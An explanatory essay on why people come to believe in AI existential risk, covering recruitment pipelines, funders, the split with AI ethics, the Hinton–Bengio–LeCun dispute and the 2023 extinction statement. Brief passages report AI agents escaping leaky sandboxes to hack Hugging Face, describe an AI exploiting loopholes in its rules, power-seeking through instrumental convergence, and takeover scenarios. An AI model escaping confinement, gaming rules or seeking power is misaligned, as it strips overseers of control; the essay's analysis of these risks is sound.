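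Prize competitions look most like an attempt to find out whether the community is wrong. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries that raised new considerations about AI timelines and risk, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It wanted arguments that could change its own views. The FTX Future Fund had announced a similar competition before the fund closed. But entrants probably already follow the donor's thinking, so a contest can easily miss the objections of researchers who find the whole subject absurd.

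### From reading group to job

Leila, a hypothetical computer science student, joins a reading group because a friend runs it. The group reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two books by other philosophers, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Ahmed describes these books as the growing community's canon. If arguments persuade Leila at any stage, they probably do so here, when she first reads them at length. But the group chose the books, and all three authors take the danger seriously. Students who find the argument weak stop coming, and usually nobody records why.

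Leila then takes a course. EA Crux Project reports that 37% of the people who took BlueDot's 2022 course work full-time in AI safety. Many of them had probably already decided to enter the field and took the course to get in, since a course alone is unlikely to turn so many newcomers into specialists.

Next she applies to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. According to Longterm Wiki, 78% of former participants work on alignment. From this point the people around Leila probably influence her more than the books do. Her mentor and most of her new friends work on the same problem. If she came to doubt the problem was real, she could lose her career plan and much of her social life, far more than the one evening a week she would have given up by leaving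 the reading group.

Friendship can also keep people in the community even if they don't fully share its beliefs. Ahmed used to meet people in effective altruism clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

After the fellowship, Leila lives on a grant while she looks for a job. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 specialists, Richard Ngo said that people who are concerned about AI risk have an advantage in getting the field's jobs and grants. Donors have some reason to prefer them, just as a cancer charity would hesitate to hire someone who thought cancer harmless. Contacts also help. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. Leila ends up at a non-profit, at an AI company, or in government through a fellowship that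 places staff there.

People also leave at the later stages. Émile Torres, now a prominent critic of the movement, told Hendrix about spending ten years in it, much of that time on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics and social justice. A survey of safety researchers would not include Torres today, though it might have during those years.

Differences in who leaves at each step can compound until most of the people who remain agree. Suppose that 1,000 students attend reading groups, of whom 300 think the danger is serious and 700 are sceptical. At each of four later steps (course, fellowship, grant and job), half of the concerned students continue, but only a quarter of the sceptics do. About 19 concerned people and 3 sceptics reach a job. The concerned share has risen from 30% to nearly 90% without anyone changing their mind.

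Books and friends surely persuade some people. The programmes' career figures cannot show how many, because they count jobs rather than beliefs. To find out, a programme would have to ask all its applicants, including those it rejected, what they thought, and ask them again some years later.

People who join the community also have a reason to recruit others. *Now What?* describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The essay accepts that more people would help, but notes that if everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would do the research.

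### The donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the movement, added up its funding in the Techdirt article *2023*, a review of what she called the year of AI panic. She found that effective altruism organisations had spent half a billion dollars on AI existential risk since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz runs with his wife, Cari Tuna. The rest came from the FTX Future Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Her total excludes work on fairness, privacy and jobs.

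Half a billion dollars over ten years averages about $50 million a year, and spending has since risen. EA Crux Project puts all philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". These sums are large for a small research field but modest by the AI industry's standards. Transformer reports that the computing power to train a single frontier model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

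Weiss-Blatt calls the result a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine". Her figures show how much depended on a few people. Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, one of the field's best-known organisations. But the belief is older than the large grants, and the donors gave because they were worried themselves. Donors could decide how many people made a living working on AI risk, whereas someone equally worried about a danger that no billionaire cared about would have had to study it in their spare time.

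Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in 2022, and the Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why their study would still matter if the whole community were gone by 2023, but the community grew. This is some evidence against the view that members believed in AI existential risk only because someone paid them. It is not decisive, because the other donors stayed and ChatGPT had meanwhile made AI a subject of general interest.

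Accepting a grant is poor evidence that a researcher believes in AI existential risk. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching, and Ahmed found that they thought of the money as just another grant.

Researchers do not simply follow funding from one topic to the next. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) found that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance, by contrast, funding came before publications. According to the same analysis, the field stopped relying on one donor around 2023, when government funding overtook philanthropy. Venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

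Ahmed's complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Journals often expect scientists who take tobacco money to declare it. Ahmed says she and her colleagues have seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links with effective altruism. A reader who does not know that two organisations share a donor may treat their views as independent when they agree.

### The split with AI ethics

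AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Many of them think that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is hurting now. People who worry about extinction often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

These two fields may not need to be separate. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring software. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their own work.

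Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms. A language model checked whether each match was relevant, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They found that 9.5% of papers were mixed, and the rest divided almost evenly into pure safety and pure ethics.

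Roytburg and Miller then built a network of authors with more than one paper, linking any two who had written one together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same authors. The two camps are therefore more separate than they would be by chance, but still partly connected.

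Their claim that a few brokers connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the top 1% still lay on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration arises because prolific authors connect everyone in the network, whatever they work on. The two fields also do not seem sealed off from each other. In the network, 51% of authors counted as mixed, although a single paper with terms from both lists was enough to put an author in that group.

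Co-authorship is weak evidence of what researchers believe. People write together because they share an office, a grant or a method. Heart surgeons seldom publish with dermatologists, but that doesn't mean they disagree about medicine. Roytburg and Miller count problems such as keeping a system reliable on unfamiliar data as safety research, and a researcher can work on those while thinking an AI takeover far-fetched. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where the people most worried about extinction publish much of their work.

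The network is more useful for showing which people are likely to hear each other's opinions in informal conversation. If safety researchers give higher estimates of the risk than ethics researchers do, the network cannot show whether they picked up those estimates from their colleagues or chose colleagues who already agreed with them.

### The charge of insularity

Eight of the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* shared outsiders' criticism that the field is too insular. Two of the eight thought safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly on the grounds that extinction matters infinitely more. Four interviewees thought people deferred too much to leading figures such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

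Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, describes donors and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities and are often friends or partners. It warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. One group of critics sees that danger in research on "scheming", meaning AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals. They compare it with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, when researchers hoped that apes could talk and so read too much into the animals' signs. These critics take the risk from scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

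Independent checks of alignment research seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small, Navaie alone classified the papers, and there was no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, so the study can't show whether alignment research does worse than other AI research.

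Defenders answer that universities left them little choice. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Publication is also slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research likens to three years in any other field.

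This explains how the separate institutions arose better than it explains why they persist. Safety is now fashionable in computer science departments, and plenty of students want to study it. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Another defence is that every new field recruits believers, since the first people to study a danger are bound to be those who think it exists. Oncologists believe in cancer, and nobody distrusts oncology for that reason. But oncologists can learn within months or years that they were wrong, because they see whether their patients get better. Researchers can test parts of the case for AI risk in the laboratory, but not the claim that people will permanently lose control of AI. When evidence is slow to reveal mistakes,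 it matters more who enters the field and whom they listen to.

The critics have a similar problem. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. To get round this, they gathered papers on power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, including Ahmed's study, and had the contributors review one another's work. The safety community responded to much the same complaint in much the same way, and in both cases the reviewers were probably sympathetic.

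The members' disagreements are the best evidence against groupthink. In interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, seven of the 17 specialists accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven wanted regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Nine thought the field relied too heavily on abstract theory, particularly the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that a small elite would use AI to make extreme inequality permanent, and put the chance of that at about 5%. Alex Turner thought the technical scenarios behind calls for a pause were baseless.

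These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. The interviewer looked for a variety of opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement, but could not get anyone from MIRI, whose views would have widened it. The interviews show that members can disagree about what the danger is and what to do about it and still belong. Because everyone in the sample already accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk, the interviews cannot show what happens to a member who decides there is no danger.

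## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: shared expertise, opposite conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, and Obsolete names them as the lead signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun does not worry about extinction "at all". All three were established researchers before the AI safety community had forums, courses and grants. They understand neural networks about equally well, so differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain their disagreement.

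### Before ChatGPT

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he gave no thought to harmful uses of his research for most of a career that began in 1986, because AI was so far from human abilities. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours. He understood the argument but did not change his research. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look so different from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

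The evidence about Hinton's earlier views is mixed. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) listed him among reputable researchers to show that MIRI's concerns were respectable. But in November 2026 he told an audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be a good thing if neural networks became more intelligent than people, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Both could be true, since Bengio was also glad that some people studied AI safety while he expected AI to turn out well. MIRI's list is weak evidence in any case, because MIRI compiled it to win an argument.

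LeCun was publicly sceptical well before ChatGPT. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that machines need not have this drive because they did not evolve.

### What changed in 2023

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and took those he found as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its successes impressed him more. It had mastered language, which he had not expected, and GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this with more computing power and data and no new principle. Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning required ingredients that existing systems lacked, and had spent two years on a method that might supply them. If the gap was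 already closing, human-level AI could be near. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

In a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, Hinton argued that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because digital hardware has advantages over brains. Computers calculate exactly, and copies of one network can study different data and pool what they learn. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, so passing on a trillion 16-bit parameters (the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned) by speech would take about 13,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who can teach a skill without describing every synapse. The argument also supports only the claim that machines will become more capable than people, not any claim about what goals they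 will have.

Bengio saw from AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet, how easily someone could give such a system goals. He started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. New evidence about timing had first led him to take seriously an argument he had known since 2019.

Bengio's feelings mattered too. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, then a toddler. He told TIME that ChatGPT gave him a "visceral" reaction, and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

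### LeCun's case and Bengio's replies

LeCun has mostly made his case in interviews and debates, while Bengio has written long replies to the sceptics. These include *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023 and *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. The second followed many debates with LeCun, whom Bengio calls a friend. Comparing Bengio's essays with LeCun's spoken remarks favours Bengio. One of the fuller summaries of LeCun's position, Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), also comes from someone who openly disagrees with LeCun.

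LeCun's best-known claim is that language models are not a path to human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he sees them as a "dead end". In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he says they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build "world models", which are meant to do both. Bengio agrees that pieces of human-level AI are missing. But billions of dollars are going into the search for them, and someone could find them within a few years, while governments may need longer than that to pass laws and agree on treaties. LeCun himself accepts that superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future, and his company is trying to supply some of the missing pieces. His criticism of language models is therefore a reason to expect the danger later,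 or from a different kind of system, but it does not rule the danger out.

LeCun's reassurance depends more on the claim that engineers can build safe objectives into AI. He argues that people will make AI docile and will not build it if it isn't safe. Bengio replies that nobody can write down completely what a system must not do. Suppose a company tells an AI system to win a contract without breaking the rules. If an honest bid can't win, the system will look for a move that obeys the wording of the rules and still wins, as a clever team of lawyers might. A more capable system will find more such moves. LeCun could answer that companies already exploit loopholes and that societies cope by changing the law. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do so against a system far more capable than they are. He also points to fossil fuel companies and the makers of the drug thalidomide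 as evidence that firms do not always choose safety over profit.

LeCun argues that being intelligent is separate from wanting to control others. Bengio can accept this and still expect that a system could seek survival and power, either because they help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence) or because somebody deliberately makes them its aims. A system can also do great harm without wanting to dominate anyone. People, for example, did not set out to destroy most of the more than 900 species that have died out in the past 500 years. LeCun's argument counts against the fear that machines will resemble ambitious people, but it counts against instrumental convergence only if he can also show that the systems will have no lasting goals of their own. Bengio thinks designing AI purely as a tool may be a good idea, but says nobody yet knows how to do it reliably, or how to stop someone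 else from turning the tool into an agent.

LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. According to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He added that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually and in many fields. Bengio agrees that society has a chance to adapt if progress is slow enough, but he fears that a single improvement in method, combined with the huge computing resources companies already have, could produce a jump. An AI system as good as the best AI researchers could also run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working on its successor.

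If someone builds a dangerous system, LeCun expects well-meaning people to defeat it with better AI. Bengio answers that an attacker can choose a weapon that is easier to use than to stop, such as an engineered virus that could spread widely before anyone found a cure.

A poll in Bengio's FAQ helps to locate the disagreement. It asks for the probability of four events, assuming that regulation stays much as it is:

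- A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

Suppose two people both put A at 50%. One also puts B, C and D at 50% and arrives at a risk of about 19%. The other puts B at 5%, C at 1% and D at 99%, and arrives at 0.03%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 600 although they agree on how soon superhuman AI will arrive. Similarly, LeCun and Bengio seem to disagree mostly about what people will build and how well they can defend themselves.

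### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 Bengio and LeCun debated before a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

LeCun and Mitchell held different views. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that people would control it. He compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. She added that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really want. Bengio answered this argument in his FAQ, published the same month,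 writing that a machine could understand what people want without doing it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. The organisers decide the winner by the change in votes, so the sceptics won. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61% to 39%. The voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so a different set of people may have voted.

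Even a real shift of that size would not show that the sceptics had the better arguments. If one in ten people on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to just under 64%, because the majority had more people to lose. The debate is better evidence that about 90 minutes of argument between good advocates changed few minds.

### Their views in 2025 and 2026

Bengio has since turned to a technical remedy. In the talk where he mentioned his grandchild, he proposed starting with AI that is not an agent and eventually using it to build safe agents. He also presented the danger and "a safer path" in a 2025 TED talk.

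Hinton hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Hinton warned that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals developers intended. He compared human oversight of a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Paul Christiano, who gave the lectures, went further and spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that by takeover Christiano meant that AI systems "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them.

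LeCun's position has hardly changed. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and had got out because the sandboxes (closed test environments) were leaky and badly designed.

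This explanation fits Bengio's argument better than LeCun's. Bengio worries that AI systems will carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted. If leading companies build bad sandboxes, it is also harder to believe that people will simply not build unsafe AI. LeCun can reply that nobody died, that the fault was ordinary, and that engineers learn from such failures, as they did with aircraft. That is reasonable as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from.

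### Interest, freedom, colleagues and temperament

Each side suspects the other of having an interest in its conclusion. Bengio writes that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and technology lobbies. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or was due to his job at Meta. LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism. He calls Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded", and points out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

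LeCun's departure from Meta is a partial test of whether his job produced his optimism about AI risk. If it had, the optimism should have faded when he left, and it didn't. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, describes him criticising rival laboratories while raising $1 billion for his own company, whose value depends partly on language models being a dead end. That gives him a new financial interest, but he held his views on the risk before he had the company.

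The same reasoning applies to Bengio and Hinton. Bengio's reputation now depends partly on the danger being real, since he has chaired an international report on AI safety and works on a remedy. Hinton sold a company to Google and worked there for years, so his warnings cast doubt on his own life's work, though they have also given him a new public role. Both men changed their minds before taking on these roles. Financial interest is a poor guide to someone's position anyway. Amodei and Sam Altman have large stakes in selling AI, yet both warn that it could kill everyone, which LeCun calls the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

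The freedom to speak that can come late in a career explains when researchers speak out better than it explains what they believe. Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, and said he could then speak freely about the dangers of AI. But Bengio was a university professor both before and after he changed his mind, and LeCun attacked the warnings more loudly after leaving Meta.

Colleagues clearly had some influence. Bengio cites Hinton's talk as one of his reasons, so their changes of mind are not independent. If the errors in their judgements had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the two would count as about 1.3 independent opinions. Bengio also thanks 15 people at the end of his August 2023 essay, among them David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety. Bengio was therefore in touch with the safety community by then, but the acknowledgements don't show who persuaded whom. A simple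 account of social transmission doesn't explain LeCun's position, since he has heard the case many times from a friend he respects and still rejects it.

Temperament is harder to test as an explanation. LeCun attributes the fears of effective altruists in AI laboratories to "paranoia". Bengio thinks researchers, including his former self, avoid the subject because it is painful to believe that their work may be destructive. Either explanation could be used to dismiss almost any opinion. A stubborn or contrarian character does not distinguish the three men, since they all worked on neural networks when many researchers thought the approach was a dead end. A stable trait also cannot by itself explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023.

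Jedlička sees differences among such experts partly as a competition between pictures of what AI is. This fits the comparisons LeCun and Bengio choose, since LeCun compares AI to jets and Bengio compares it to a new species. Their pictures may also have affected how they reacted when ChatGPT did better than expected in 2022. Both had thought that existing systems lacked something essential. Bengio then doubted his old forecast, while LeCun kept stressing what was missing.

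### How much three people can tell us

These three are famous partly because they disagree, so they are not a random sample of experts. Even if they were, three people would be too few to show how common concern is. The chance that exactly two of the three would be concerned is about 38% whether half of all comparable experts are concerned or four in five are. They also differ in employer, friends, research programme and character, and three cases are too few to show which of these differences, if any, explains their disagreement. Their shared expertise is in making neural networks learn, which is only part of what one needs to predict the goals of future systems or the behaviour of companies and governments. Bengio acknowledges this when he says his poll requires knowledge of several fields.

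Their explanations are useful evidence, but people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. Bengio's account deserves more weight than most because he wrote it within months of the events, described the observations in order, and admitted motives that don't reflect well on his reasoning. Even so, some details changed between tellings. In June 2023 he said his earlier forecast for superhuman AI had been 20 to 100 years, but in August he said decades to centuries. He was 95% confident in his new range in June and 90% in August. Hinton's remark about what he and his peers used to assume came more than three years after he began to warn the public, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought at the time.

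LeCun has not changed his mind, so there are fewer clues to why he holds his view. He may have kept it because it survived every objection or because he stopped weighing objections. One of his forecasts offers a little evidence. According to a commenter on Von Wendt's essay, he predicted at the Munk Debate that language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later they were not, and in Seoul he said that AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. An AI system would need those skills most to help build its successor. Yet he was no more worried than before, which suggests that his confidence never depended mainly on the limits of language models.

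## The 2023 extinction statement and the move into government

In the spring of 2023, as Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, two non-profits asked other experts to sign similar warnings. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March, and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May. By November, 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

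### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. A week after the letter's date, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

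The letter listed propaganda, the loss of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation as dangers, which gave people different reasons to sign. It cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but also a paper by Emily Bender and others. Bender, a linguist, co-wrote an article that same year against "end-of-humanity hype".

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of these people had much hope that the pause would happen, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. Respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and many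 were worried about misinformation, unemployment or the power of a few companies. James Koppel, an exception, was extremely worried about existential risk and thought that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

The sample is small, and the signatories chose whether to reply. Critics had also been attacking the letter for weeks before the interviews, so some signatories may have played down their agreement with it. Even so, given the interviews, a signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of belief in existential risk. Who signed early also depended on whom the Future of Life Institute thought to ask, since it had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication.

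### One sentence

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement urging the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with other large-scale dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The statement did not give reasons for concern or propose a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them, and that a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

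More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories. One likely reason is that a company that supported the pause would have had to stop its most important work for six months, whereas the extinction statement committed it to nothing in particular.

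DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. A biologist who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could therefore sign it alongside a computer scientist who fears a takeover by AI systems. The biologist might want to keep the most capable models inside a few trusted companies, while the computer scientist might want those companies to stop developing them.

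People who think extinction very unlikely could also sign the statement. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a danger to the whole species. By that standard, a one in 100,000 chance of extinction from AI is a hundred times too high, so someone who gave that estimate could sign in good conscience, even though they would count as sceptical in a survey of P(doom).

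The signatures are not independent judgements. Roose reports that a few well-known experts, including Hinton, saw the statement first, and that it then reached the AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Some of those employees may have signed because Hinton did, as in an information cascade.

People can also keep quiet about their concerns because others do. Center for AI Safety staff wrote in the preface to the *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned, so that each expert would know about the others and know that the others knew. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. If he was right, the statement mostly revealed existing beliefs. It could still have changed what others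 believed, because researchers who had taken their colleagues' silence for scepticism now had reason to reconsider.

### From the statement to Bletchley

Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) objects that he presented a deeply divided field as if it agreed. He also turned the statement's claim about priorities into a claim about the size of the danger. The center had encouraged this reading with a press release headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

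In her September 2023 address to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement word for word (von der Leyen, 2023). She then urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before anyone signed the statement. She also suggested a global panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models. The supercomputer offer makes more sense as industrial policy than as a response to a threat of extinction.

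Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned problems of control, fairness, bias and privacy, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text does not contain the word "extinction", and a government could agree to all of it even if it thought an AI takeover was impossible. Britain also turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state institute of its kind.

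### Routes into government

Public testimony was the most visible route into government. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation. He, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei also met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month. Because testimony is public, outsiders can check it, answer it and compare it with what a company does about particular rules. DW reported that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the planned AI Act, then withdrew the threat.

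In Britain, advisers mattered more. According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the taskforce's advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, along with the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Bengio and Christiano knew the arguments well, but they were the only AI researchers on the seven-member board, and both were already concerned about existential risk. Officials who relied on the board would have heard the sceptical case second-hand, if at all. The government then commissioned Bengio to chair an international scientific report on frontier AI.

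The third route was paid placements. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He described a network that pushed policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda. In a summary for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert and noted Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

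The Horizon Institute, which runs one of these fellowships, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports this reply alongside an objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, who saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that matter to their funder. Both could be right, since a programme that does not screen applicants for ideology can still attract mostly people who share the funder's concerns.

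Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe one case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence, but it demonstrates only access. To show influence, they would need evidence that Heinrich's positions changed after Katz arrived, since a senator already interested in AI is also more likely to want an AI fellow.

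Recruitment to the new safety institute brought the AI safety community into government most directly. Computer Weekly reported that the British taskforce's researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety and two other safety organisations. By September, the Center for AI Safety, which had written the extinction statement in May, was also one of the taskforce's first partners, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. The AI Safety Institute credits David Krueger, a researcher whom Bengio had thanked in his essay, with spending six months helping to set it up.

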